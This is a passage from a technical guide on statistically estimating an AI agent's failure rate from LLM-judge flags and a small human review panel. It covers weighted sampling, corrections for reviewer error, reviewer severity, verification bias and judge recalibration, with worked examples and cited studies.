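Weighting can make the estimate much less precise when a judge is confident in a wrong verdict. Suppose 100 of the company's missed failures are refunds of the wrong amount, like the $24 refund, and the judge passes them with such high confidence that each has a selection probability of 0.003%. In 99.7% of weeks, the team would read none of them. In the remaining weeks, it would usually read one, count it as 33,333 failures, and raise the estimated failure rate by 33 percentage points. The estimate would still be right on average over many years, but these 100 transcripts alone would give it a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, more than twice that of a simple random sample.

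*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in weighted estimates of rare failures. Where the sampling covered the failures worst, the estimates were either far below the directly counted rate or, when one rare failure was sampled and dominated the result, far above it.

The simplest remedy is to mix in uniform sampling:

new πᵢ = (1 − τ) × old πᵢ + τ × 300 / 100,000.

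Zrnic and Candès use τ = 0.5 by default when they update the model as labels arrive. With this setting, every transcript keeps at least half the selection probability it would have in a random sample. Finding one of the wrong refunds would then raise the estimate by at most 0.67 points, and the standard error from the 100 refunds would be about 0.26 points instead of 1.8.

Mixing in uniform sampling can also reduce the error from a poor scoring rule. Sampling by the simple uncertainty score alone put 228 reviews on flagged transcripts and gave a standard error of 0.80. Mixing it half and half with uniform sampling put about 121 reviews there and lowered the standard error to 0.54.

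In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture from data. They first label a small batch to estimate how large the model's errors are on different kinds of items. They then try a range of compromises between the original and uniform probabilities, and pick the one with the lowest predicted variance. Because the error estimates may be wrong, the method assumes the worst errors within a set limit. A high limit moves the selection towards uniform sampling.

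Their preferred compromise multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. When both powers are one half, a transcript that was 100 times less likely than in a uniform draw becomes about ten times less likely, so this protects less against extreme weights than the half-and-half average does. It still gave the best results of the three versions Li and colleagues compared on survey data.

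Li and colleagues also tested the method on political bias, politeness and misinformation, using GPT-4o's stated confidence. Sampling directly by the model's stated uncertainty often produced wide confidence intervals, because the model was overconfident and some selection probabilities became tiny. The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or ordinary active sampling, and was sometimes much better than both. The mathematical guarantee applies only to large samples, and they warn that a badly chosen limit can leave the selection too close to uniform or too far from it. A team whose first batch of reviews contains only a handful of failures can hardly estimate the judge's errors, so it would probably do better with a fixed τ of 0.5.

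### A deployed system at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the share of views that go to such content, so a post with a million views counts for far more than one with ten. A company could similarly weight transcripts by the money or the number of customers involved.

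The system gives each post a sampling weight based on its views and on a risk score from an existing safety model:

weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵍ + ε).

The exponents v and g control how strongly views and risk influence the draw. If both are zero, every post has the same chance. The small constant ε keeps the risk part above zero. A post's probability p in each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts, and the estimated rate is

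Σ (views × violation / p) / Σ (views / p),

where violation is 1 or 0 and both sums cover the sampled posts.

Across three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, the risk score also narrowed the confidence intervals, although finding more violations does not guarantee a more precise rate, as the company's split of 280 and 20 reviews showed. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with an independent count.

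The risk score affects only which posts the system samples, so a change in the safety model should alter the width of the interval and not the estimate itself. When Pinterest updates the model, it checks this by running the old and new scores side by side. It also tracks the effective sample size,

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the weight that each sampled post carries in the estimate. A low value warns that a few posts dominate. It does not measure the whole benefit of a design: for the company's best split it is 246, although that split is as precise as 718 random reviews. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), another version of the paper, adds a check for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations.

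Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. It can label so many because a language model does the labelling and experts check a random subsample. Three reviewers could use the same sampling method but could not match that precision. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, changes in topics and inconsistent decisions on ambiguous posts cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does. They add that a larger sample alone will not make the rate more trustworthy where the labelling decisions are the problem.

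## How reviewer errors and a small panel distort the estimated rate

Selection weights correct for which transcripts the team reads, but they treat every reviewer's label as true. When failures are rare, even good reviewers can then produce a badly wrong rate. Suppose the hypothetical company's reviewers catch 90% of failures and correctly pass 98% of sound transcripts. Failures make up 1.975% of the pool, so on average the reviewers report

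0.90 × 1.975% + 0.02 × 98.025% = 1.78% + 1.96% = 3.74%.

More than half of the reported failures are false alarms. The reviewers wrongly fail only one sound transcript in 50, but the pool contains about 50 sound transcripts for every real failure. A larger sample would not correct this, because the estimate would still converge on 3.74% instead of the true rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Doctors who screen people for a rare disease have the same problem. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people are ill, and gave an adjustment that statisticians now call the Rogan–Gladen correction. It uses two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that reviewers catch, here 90%, and specificity is the share of sound transcripts that they pass, here 98%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues,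 in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction by writing the reported rate in terms of the true one:

reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the company, this is (0.03738 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01738 / 0.88 = 1.975%, which is the true rate.

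The team can only do this if it knows its reviewers' specificity very precisely. If it assumes 99% instead of 98%, the corrected rate is 3.1%, more than one and a half times the truth. The table shows what the same reported rate of 3.74% would become under other assumptions:

| Assumed specificity | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |
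| 97% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 98% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the estimated rate by only a few tenths of a point, while a one-point error in specificity changes it by about a point. The first row is impossible because reviewers who wrongly failed 4% of sound transcripts would have reported a failure rate above 3.74% even if the agent had made no mistakes. Edwards and colleagues advise dropping such combinations when testing a range of assumptions.

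Their worked example shows that a corrected rate can be very imprecise when specificity is estimated from few people. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had compared the test with a more reliable one and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without the virus.

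The company could measure its reviewers' specificity on refunds, where payment records show what happened. For other transcripts, it could use the overlap set. If failures are rare and reviewers err independently, two reviewers who each wrongly fail 2% of sound transcripts will disagree on about 4% of a random sample, so half the disagreement rate is a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. But if two reviewers both read 20 random transcripts a week, the team would have only about eight disagreements after ten weeks. The uncertainty about specificity alone would then add about 0.8 points to the standard error of the corrected rate, as much as the sampling error of 300 random reviews.

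The correction also increases sampling error. With 300 random transcripts and perfect labels, the standard error was 0.80 points. False alarms raise it to 1.10, and dividing by 0.88 raises it to 1.24, even if the team knows both error rates exactly.

### How weighting magnifies a false alarm

A sample that favours flagged transcripts makes some mistakes far more costly than others. If the team reads 150 flagged and 150 unflagged transcripts, each flagged one stands for about 33 transcripts in the pool and each unflagged one for about 633. The reviewers' errors then have these average effects:

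| Error | Expected number | Each counts as | Effect on the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, unflagged | 3.0 | 633 transcripts | +1.89 points |
| False alarm, flagged | 2.1 | 33 transcripts | +0.07 points |
| Missed failure, unflagged | 0.08 | 633 transcripts | −0.05 points |
| Missed failure, flagged | 4.5 | 33 transcripts | −0.15 points |

Three false alarms among the unflagged transcripts nearly double the estimated rate. False alarms also make the estimate less stable, because their number varies from week to week, and five false alarms produce an estimate 2.5 points higher than one does. The standard error is 1.21 points, compared with 0.58 if every label were right.

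These errors undo most of the benefit of careful sampling. With perfect labels, the best split, 76 flagged and 224 unflagged transcripts, lowers the standard error from 0.80 to 0.52 points. With these reviewers, the same split lowers the standard error only from 1.10 to 1.01 points, before any correction. The split relies on labels among unflagged transcripts hardly varying, but false alarms make them vary about five times as much.

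### A second reading of the rare reported failures

The team can remove most of this error with little extra reading, because reviewers report an average of only 3.7 failures in 150 unflagged transcripts. Three of those are false alarms. A second reviewer can independently read each transcript reported as a failure, and the team can count it only if both reviewers fail it. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that both wrongly fail a sound transcript is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. The chance that both catch a true failure is 90% × 90%, or 81%.

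| Rule for unflagged transcripts | Extra reviews | Failures caught | Sound transcripts wrongly failed | Average estimate for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | None | 90% | 2% | 3.74% |
| A second reviewer must confirm | About 4 | 81% | 0.04% | 1.84% |
| A third reviewer breaks any tie | About 7 | 89% | 0.08% | 1.92% |

Four extra reviews change the estimate from 1.8 points too high to about 0.1 points too low, and reduce the standard error from 1.21 to 0.55 points. The tie-break takes three more reviews and recovers most of the lost failures.

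Second readings chosen case by case would bias the estimated rate. This rule avoids that bias because the team fixes it in advance and applies it to every reported failure in the group. The team can also put the rule's own sensitivity (81%) and specificity (99.96%) into the Rogan–Gladen formula. The same rule would be a poor choice for flagged transcripts, where false alarms add little to the estimate and missed failures are the larger problem. It would require 43 more reviews there and lower the estimate to 1.64%.

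These transcripts should go into the normal queue, like other repeat reviews, so that the second reviewer cannot tell that a colleague has failed them.

A second reading helps less when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the agent pays some refunds under a promotion whose terms do not appear in the transcript, so every reviewer takes them for violations. If such cases cause half of the three false alarms, about 1.5 remain after the second reading and add 0.95 points to the estimated rate. A failure that every reviewer overlooks never reaches the second reader, because the first reviewer doesn't flag it.

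Reviewers may also make mistakes on the same transcripts because those transcripts are hard. The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater fixed error rates. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easy it is to guess. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* models the correlation between experts directly, and simulates how useful one more expert's opinion would be before anyone asks for it. Both approaches need far more repeated labels than three people produce in a week. Since only about four transcripts are in question, the company can instead look up the payment record or ask whoever wrote the rule.

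### What three reviewers can say about experts in general

Even reviewers who never make mistakes may apply different standards. In one study of agent transcripts, three annotators called between 57% and 74% of the same transcripts informative. Suppose the company's three reviewers would mark 20%, 30% and 40% of the same flagged transcripts as failures. The average is 30%, but a different panel of three equally qualified experts might have averaged 25% or 37%.

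If R reviewers each read an equal share of n transcripts, the variance of the average is

variance = (variance between reviewers) / R + (variance within reviewers) / n.

The first term depends only on the number of reviewers. The standard deviation of 20, 30 and 40 is 10 points, so the panel contributes 10 / √3, or about 5.8 points, however many transcripts its members read:

| Flagged transcripts read | Standard error without the reviewer term | Standard error with it |
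|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 3,000 | 0.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 30,000 | 0.3 points | 5.8 points |

Omitting the reviewer term from the interval means treating all 300 labels as independent, although each reviewer's 100 labels share one person's severity. That interval would run from about 25% to 35%. Adding the reviewer term widens it to between 18% and 42%, which is still too narrow because the team has estimated the spread of all experts from three people. The usual adjustment for so few observations widens it further, to roughly 5% to 55%.

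The panel's contribution is larger when reviewers read unequal shares of the transcripts. If one reviewer reads 80% and the other two read 10% each, the contribution rises from 5.8 to 8.1 points because the result depends mostly on one person.

Whether to include the reviewer term depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on panels of language models that rate language learners' responses, explains that the analyst can treat the panel as fixed and leave the term out if the panel itself is the measuring instrument. The result then describes only what this panel judges, so a claim about what any capable rater would judge has to include the term. The company can reasonably use the narrower interval, which omits the term, to track "failures according to our team" from week to week, but it needs the wider one to tell a regulator that "experts consider 30% of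 these transcripts failures."

Small differences between reviewers on unflagged transcripts can contribute more to the standard error of the pool's failure rate than large differences on flagged ones. Flagged transcripts make up only 5% of the pool, so the spread from 20% to 40% on them contributes only 0.29 points. If the reviewers' false-alarm rates on unflagged transcripts were 1%, 2% and 3%, that spread would contribute 0.55 points.

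### Rotating reviewers

An agent can seem to get better or worse because its reviewers have changed. If the company's most lenient reviewer goes on holiday and the other two share the work, the reported rate among flagged transcripts rises from 30% to 35% with no change in the agent.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found this kind of effect in reviews of a deployed AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter reviewer, B, joined and took about half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. A and B differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score, so B's arrival flattened the raw trend. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

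Their formula for the average score of a batch is

batch average = agent's reliability + Σ (reviewer's share of the batch × reviewer's severity) + sampling noise.

When shares change, the middle term changes too. The team can separate this change from a change in the agent's reliability if reviewers overlap in time. Within one batch the agent is the same for everyone, so a gap between two reviewers' averages reflects a difference in their severity. The change in one reviewer's average between two batches then shows how much the agent's reliability changed. The reviewers can read different transcripts, as long as the team assigns them at random.

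For the company, rotation means giving each reviewer a random third of the flagged transcripts and a random third of the unflagged ones every week. With one person reading all the unflagged ones, false alarms could add 0.9 points to the estimate if that person's false-alarm rate was 1%, or 2.8 points if it was 3%. Sending the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer would invalidate the comparison, because that person's transcripts would contain more failures. A reviewer who became stricter over time would also invalidate it.

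Zhang and Esposito also warn against subtracting a single overall severity figure for each reviewer. A reviewer may be harsh on tone and lenient on refunds, so a company that corrected only for the average could fix the wrong problem.

Rotation puts everyone's labels on one scale, but it cannot show whose scale is right. In the interview study, the adjusted trend is on reviewer A's scale. It is evidence that the agent improved, which is often what a company needs, but it does not show what a wider group of experts would call acceptable.

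### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the failure rate and every reviewer's severity together, and treats the reviewers as a sample from a larger population. This keeps the team from overreacting to small samples. Suppose a reviewer marks 12 of 25 flagged transcripts as failures in a week, or 48%, when the usual rate is 30% and reviewers typically differ from it by 10 points. Chance alone could move a rate based on 25 transcripts by about 9 points, so the model would estimate this reviewer's long-run rate at around 40%. As the reviewer labels more transcripts, the estimate depends less on the group and more on that reviewer's own record.

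*Skewed Score* (2025) applies such models to simulated examples of human and automated grading and comes with an open-source package, HiBayes. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because each expert rated each system several times, and treating those ratings as unrelated would have exaggerated the certainty of the results.

Ignoring which ratings came from the same person can greatly exaggerate the statistical evidence for a difference between models. In their May 2026 study, Pandita and colleagues compared two artificial models on chatbot safety using 5,000 labels. When they ignored which ratings came from the same person, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019. When they resampled both raters and items, it was 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

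That procedure works less well for three reviewers than for the 123 in their data. When three people are redrawn with replacement from a panel of three, one in nine of the resulting panels consists of the same person three times, and on average the procedure understates the spread between reviewers. If the three reviewers' rates were 20%, 30% and 40%, it would give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points instead of 5.8.

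A hierarchical model has a similar weakness, because three reviewers are too few to estimate well how much experts in general vary. The team can take a plausible spread from other studies, but the width of the interval will then depend heavily on that choice. The only direct remedy is to add more reviewers. If 12 experts each read 25 flagged transcripts, the standard error is 3.9 points, and three reviewers could not get it that low even by reading the entire flagged group.

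### Research on estimation with imperfect labels

Most recent work treats the human label as the truth and the judge's label as imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the two main ways to correct a judge's estimated rate. One is the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity estimated from a small set of human labels. The other is prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error in that set from its overall rate. The paper proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise. For yes-or-no labels, no method can be more precise than its tuned version without further information.

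The gap is widest for poor judges. In simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time on both kinds of case, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.2 here, so it magnifies every error fivefold. On real comparisons between chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of the data, Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide.

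The ranking also holds for the company's judge. With 300 random reviews, correcting the judge's flags by Rogan–Gladen would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.14 for plain prediction-powered inference and 0.71 for the tuned version. So the team should not use Rogan–Gladen to correct its judge. But prediction-powered inference cannot replace Rogan–Gladen for correcting the reviewers, because it pulls the judge's rate towards the rate the reviewers report. With the error-prone reviewers, it would converge on 3.74%.

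Reusing old error rates can be worse than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons in which two models' scores are corrected with the same estimated judge error rates. In a simulation where the judge was much better at grading one model than the other, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one. On a set of biology questions, the corrected scores put two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

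The same thing could happen to the company after an update. Suppose the new agent's failure rate is 1.5%, down from 1.975%, but its terser style leads reviewers to wrongly fail 2.5% of sound transcripts instead of 2%. The reported rate rises from 3.74% to 3.81%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 2.06%, so the agent seems to have gotten worse even though it improved. The team should remeasure its reviewers' error rates after any large change in the agent.

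Limits on the error rates can keep a correction from producing absurd results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% with cases grouped by the judge's confidence. A review team could place similar limits on its reviewers' specificity, though the table of assumptions shows that the estimated rate still varies widely when specificity is between 97% and 99%.

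Uncertainty about error rates can also decide whether a system passes a safety threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the reported one, then lower that limit to allow for chance. Their method concerns judges, but the arithmetic also works for reviewers. Suppose the company has promised a failure rate below 3%, and its reviewers report 3.74% after 3,000 random reviews:

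1. At exactly 3% true failures, the reviewers would report 0.90 × 3% + 0.02 × 97%, or 4.64%.
2. To keep the risk of wrongly passing a bad agent at 5%, the company lowers this limit by 1.645 standard errors, to 4.01%. The agent passes.
3. If the company has instead estimated its reviewers' error rates from 100 known failures and 1,000 known sound transcripts, the extra uncertainty lowers the limit to 3.68%. The agent no longer passes.

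Feng and colleagues found the same penalty in their experiments, where every practical method did worse than an ideal method that was given the judge's exact error rates.

Training and certification do not guarantee reliable labels. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) analysed ratings of elementary-school mathematics lessons by 63 experts who had passed certification exams and attended calibration meetings every two weeks. On four aspects of teaching, lasting differences between teachers accounted for between 9% and 15% of the variation in ratings. The rest included differences between a teacher's own lessons as well as rater error, so a single rating revealed very little about a teacher.

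Hardy then used a hierarchical model to separate two kinds of rater error, which were how far a rater's scores sat above or below the estimated true score and how much they scattered. Having raters read more averages out only the scatter. The study also tested language models trained on these ratings. Some outperformed the human experts on the usual agreement measures, but closer tests revealed spurious correlations and racial bias. Agreement with unreliable labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good.

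A company with few experts can also draw on a larger, less skilled group. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a hierarchical model built at Meta that combines expert and crowd labels for yes-or-no tasks. Its estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and less variable than those from expert labels alone, and Meta uses it to measure models in production. The hypothetical company could similarly have trained customer-service staff label many transcripts and experts label some of them. This would reduce sampling error, but the experts would still set the standard, so their shared mistakes would remain.

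### Reporting a range

If reviewers interpret a rule differently, the failure rate can't be corrected for reviewer error until somebody decides what the rule means, because there is no agreed correct answer to measure errors against. Guerdan and colleagues model differences in how raters interpret a task separately from lapses of attention. Until the company settles on one interpretation, it can report a failure rate for each.

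Suppose the company's 1,975 failures include 400 booking changes in which the agent stated the price but did not wait for the customer's agreement. The failure rate is 1.975% if "confirm the price" means "get the customer's agreement" and 1.575% if it means "state the price". More reviews would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the difference between them. The team can estimate both rates from a single reading of each transcript if the review form has a box for failures that depend on the disputed rule.

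Reporting results by reviewer shows which conclusions depend on one person. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of team creativity, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. All four rated submissions from the "early-search" condition above those from the "later-selection" condition, so that finding does not depend on how harshly each rater scored. But one rater's scores differed little between work done with and without AI, an exception that a pooled average would have hidden.

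A team can also recompute the estimate with each reviewer left out in turn. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports that the AI scored an average of 1.35 points higher than human audiologists on 58 simulated cases. The advantage stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points when any one of the four raters was left out, so no single rater produced the result.

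For the company's flagged transcripts, the report would give the 30% average alongside the three reviewers' own rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Leaving out each reviewer in turn would give averages of 35%, 30% and 25%. A single week is too short for this comparison, because two equally strict reviewers with about 25 flagged transcripts each could easily differ by 15 points by chance. After ten weeks, the standard error of the difference between two reviewers would be about four points, small enough to detect a 20-point gap.

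## Using reviews to improve the judge, the rubric and the tests

Suppose a reviewer finds the $24 refund that should have been $240, in a transcript that the judge passed. The label counts towards the failure rate, and it is also evidence of how often the judge misses failures. It may show that the rubric's refund rule needs an example. The team can turn the conversation into a regression test, which checks that a fault the company has repaired does not come back, and next week's priority scores can favour similar refunds. Each of these uses depends on information that the team must store with the label:

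| Use of the review | What to store | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and recalibrating the judge | Selection probability, judge version, the judge's verdict | Unweighted reviews misstate the judge's errors, and a new prompt or model makes different ones |
| Revising the rubric | Reviewer, rubric version, written reason | A split may come from an unclear rule or from one reviewer's severity |
| Adding a regression test | Rubric version, agent version, tool results | The right outcome may change when the rule does |
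| Updating the priority scores | Selection probability, judge version, reason for selection | Scores learned from flagged transcripts may not hold for the others |

Review software may not have a place for all of this. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, Inspect Scout saves the agent's model and the version of the judge's code with each result, but it has no dedicated field for the reviewer or the selection probability. A team would have to add both as metadata.

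### Verification bias

The hypothetical company's judge flags 1,500 of 1,975 failures, a sensitivity of 76%, and passes 94,525 of 98,025 sound transcripts, a specificity of 96%. The team has to estimate these rates from its reviews, and the answer depends heavily on which ones it uses:

| Reviews | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 flagged transcripts | 100% | 0% |
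| 150 flagged and 150 unflagged, unweighted | 98% | 59% |
| The same 300, weighted by selection probability | 76% | 96% |

Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts cannot find failures that the judge missed, so the judge seems to catch everything. With the equal split, reviewers find 45.75 failures on average, and 45 of those (98%) are in flagged transcripts, because the sample covers a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts.

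Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors order a more reliable follow-up test mostly for patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five prove to have cancer. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. Correcting for who had a biopsy changes the sensitivity to 57% and the specificity to 91%.

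*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this mistake, verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related problem, in which researchers check positive results with a better method than negative ones. This makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The company would make this second mistake if it checked flagged refunds against payment records but only skimmed the unflagged ones.

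Weighting restores the right totals on average, 1,500 failures caught and 475 missed, but the estimate of missed failures depends on less than one observed failure a week. In 47% of weeks, the team would find no unflagged failure and estimate the judge's sensitivity at 100%. Finding one would give an estimate of 70%, and finding two would give 54%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where going from two missed cancers to one raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

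The team should therefore combine weeks as long as the agent and the judge stay the same. A judge can have high overall accuracy but low sensitivity. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right on about 95% of the company's transcripts while missing three-quarters of the failures. In the same paper, correcting for this bias with a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%.

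### Recalibrating the judge

To recalibrate a judge, the team replaces its scores with the failure rates that reviewers found. If the judge gives the transcripts it flags a 90% chance of being failures but reviewers fail 30% of them, the corrected score is 30%. This makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but doesn't make the judge better at telling failures from passes. To improve that, the team has to change the judge's instructions, its examples or the information it receives.

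The team cannot fairly test the judge on labels it used for tuning. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on practical experience rather than experiments, recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. Between 10% and 20% of them can go into the judge's prompt. The team tunes the judge on about half of the rest and saves the other half for one final test. Ideally, each half contains 30 to 50 failures. The company could collect that many failures in two or three weeks if it counted all kinds together, but collecting enough of a single rare kind could take months. Nearly all of them would also come from flagged transcripts, so the final test would still reveal little about what the judge misses.

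Estimates can also be biased when the labelled transcripts differ from the ones the judge is now scoring. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study calibration sets, which are items labelled by both a human and the judge. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the new data, but that the failure rate may differ. Under that assumption, the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased but prediction-powered inference does not, so its greater precision is of little use. They confirmed the difference in bias in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the new data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set.

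The assumption fails when the judge's flags determine which transcripts enter the calibration set. In one situation the company could face, the agent starts failing on 4% of transcripts in the same ways as before, and the team still relies on old labels. In another, the true failure rate is 1.975%, and the team uses this week's equal split but forgets to apply the weights.

| Method | Old labels, true rate 4% | Unweighted equal split, true rate 1.975% |
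|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.0% | Below zero |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.4% | Below zero |
| Failure rate of each group × its share of the pool | 2.4% | 1.975% |

When the agent fails more often, the judge still catches 76% of failures, but 47% of its flags are correct instead of 30%, so the old failure rates for each group are out of date. Fresh labels fix this. The equal split doesn't change the failure rate within each group, but it distorts sensitivity and specificity, which makes the Rogan–Gladen correction invalid. Weights correct that distortion.

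Lee and colleagues also offer a way to narrow the confidence interval. The expert team labels about ten failures and ten passes, then calculates how many more of each to collect. A company with rare failures should be careful, because the easiest way to collect them is to read transcripts the judge has flagged, and a calibration set built that way would put the judge's sensitivity at 100%.

### Rewriting the rubric where models disagree

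Disagreement between models can show which parts of a rubric need work. Nakamura and colleagues found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on political science texts where language models strongly disagreed. They tested whether experts could use such cases to improve a codebook, the researchers' equivalent of a rubric.

Their codebook had 29 labels for what a mathematics tutor does in a line of conversation, plus "none". Two education experts wrote a first version by January 2026. Over the next six months, they labelled new lines each week, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. He and colleagues went back to the January version and asked six models from different companies to apply it to 6,595 lines that the experts had never seen. They scored disagreement on each line as

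disagreement = entropy of the six votes / log₂ 6,

which is 0 if all the models agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if each chooses a different label. They then averaged these scores for each label to rank the 30 labels from most to least disputed.

The experts tried three ways of improving the January codebook, each aimed at 12 labels:

- **Editing proposals.** A model rewrote the entries after seeing the disputed lines, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited its changes.
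- **Answering questions.** A model turned the disputes into six questions per label, such as what separates it from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the conversations, and the model used their answers to revise the codebook.
- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 disputed lines and explained each choice, without seeing any model's answer or which label had led to a line's selection. A model then rewrote the 24 entries that the experts had used.

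To compare the codebooks, the same six models applied each one to 4,032 other lines on which the experts had agreed a label. He and colleagues combined the models' answers in eight ways and averaged the results:

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1 on the ten most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version | – | 53.4% | 0.30 |
| Rewritten by a model alone | None | 53.1% | 0.32 |
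| Editing proposals, best version | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.35 |
| Answering questions, best version | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.53 |
| Labelling with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.57 |
| Experts' own July version | About 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% | 0.43 |

Editing the model's guesses achieved almost nothing. The model lacked information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts favoured, and corrections conveyed this poorly. Labelling with reasons provided it directly. The questions were more demanding, but the experts rated them best for raising distinctions they hadn't considered.

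The comparison with 300 hours exaggerates the saving because the experts did these three hours of exercises after finishing the six-month project and could draw on what they had learned. They also did the exercises in the same order, with labelling last. The July codebook may have been at a disadvantage because the experts did not revisit labels they had agreed under earlier rules. The test measured how well models followed each codebook, so the version that works best for models may be harder for people to use. Because the study covered only one project and two experts, the ranking of the methods is more convincing than the size of the gains.

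The company could run several models on a sample of its pool and look for the rules the models disagree on, such as "confirm the price before changing a booking". Labelling 120 disputed transcripts at 24 minutes each would take 48 hours, or 40% of the weekly budget. Labelling 20 a week would spread the work over six weeks. A model can draft the new wording from the reviewers' labels and reasons, but whoever owns the rule should approve it, because choosing between "state the price" and "get the customer's agreement" means deciding how to treat customers.

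### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

If two reviewers disagree on 12% of transcripts, a judge that disagrees with each of them on 12% may be as good as a third reviewer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, turn this idea into a statistical test. It needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items. For the company, it would work like this:

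1. Draw transcripts at random from the labelled set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Pick three reviewers' labels for each transcript.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, for both panels.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha plus a small margin exceeds the human panel's in at least 95% of the repetitions.

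The default margin for a panel of three is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel),

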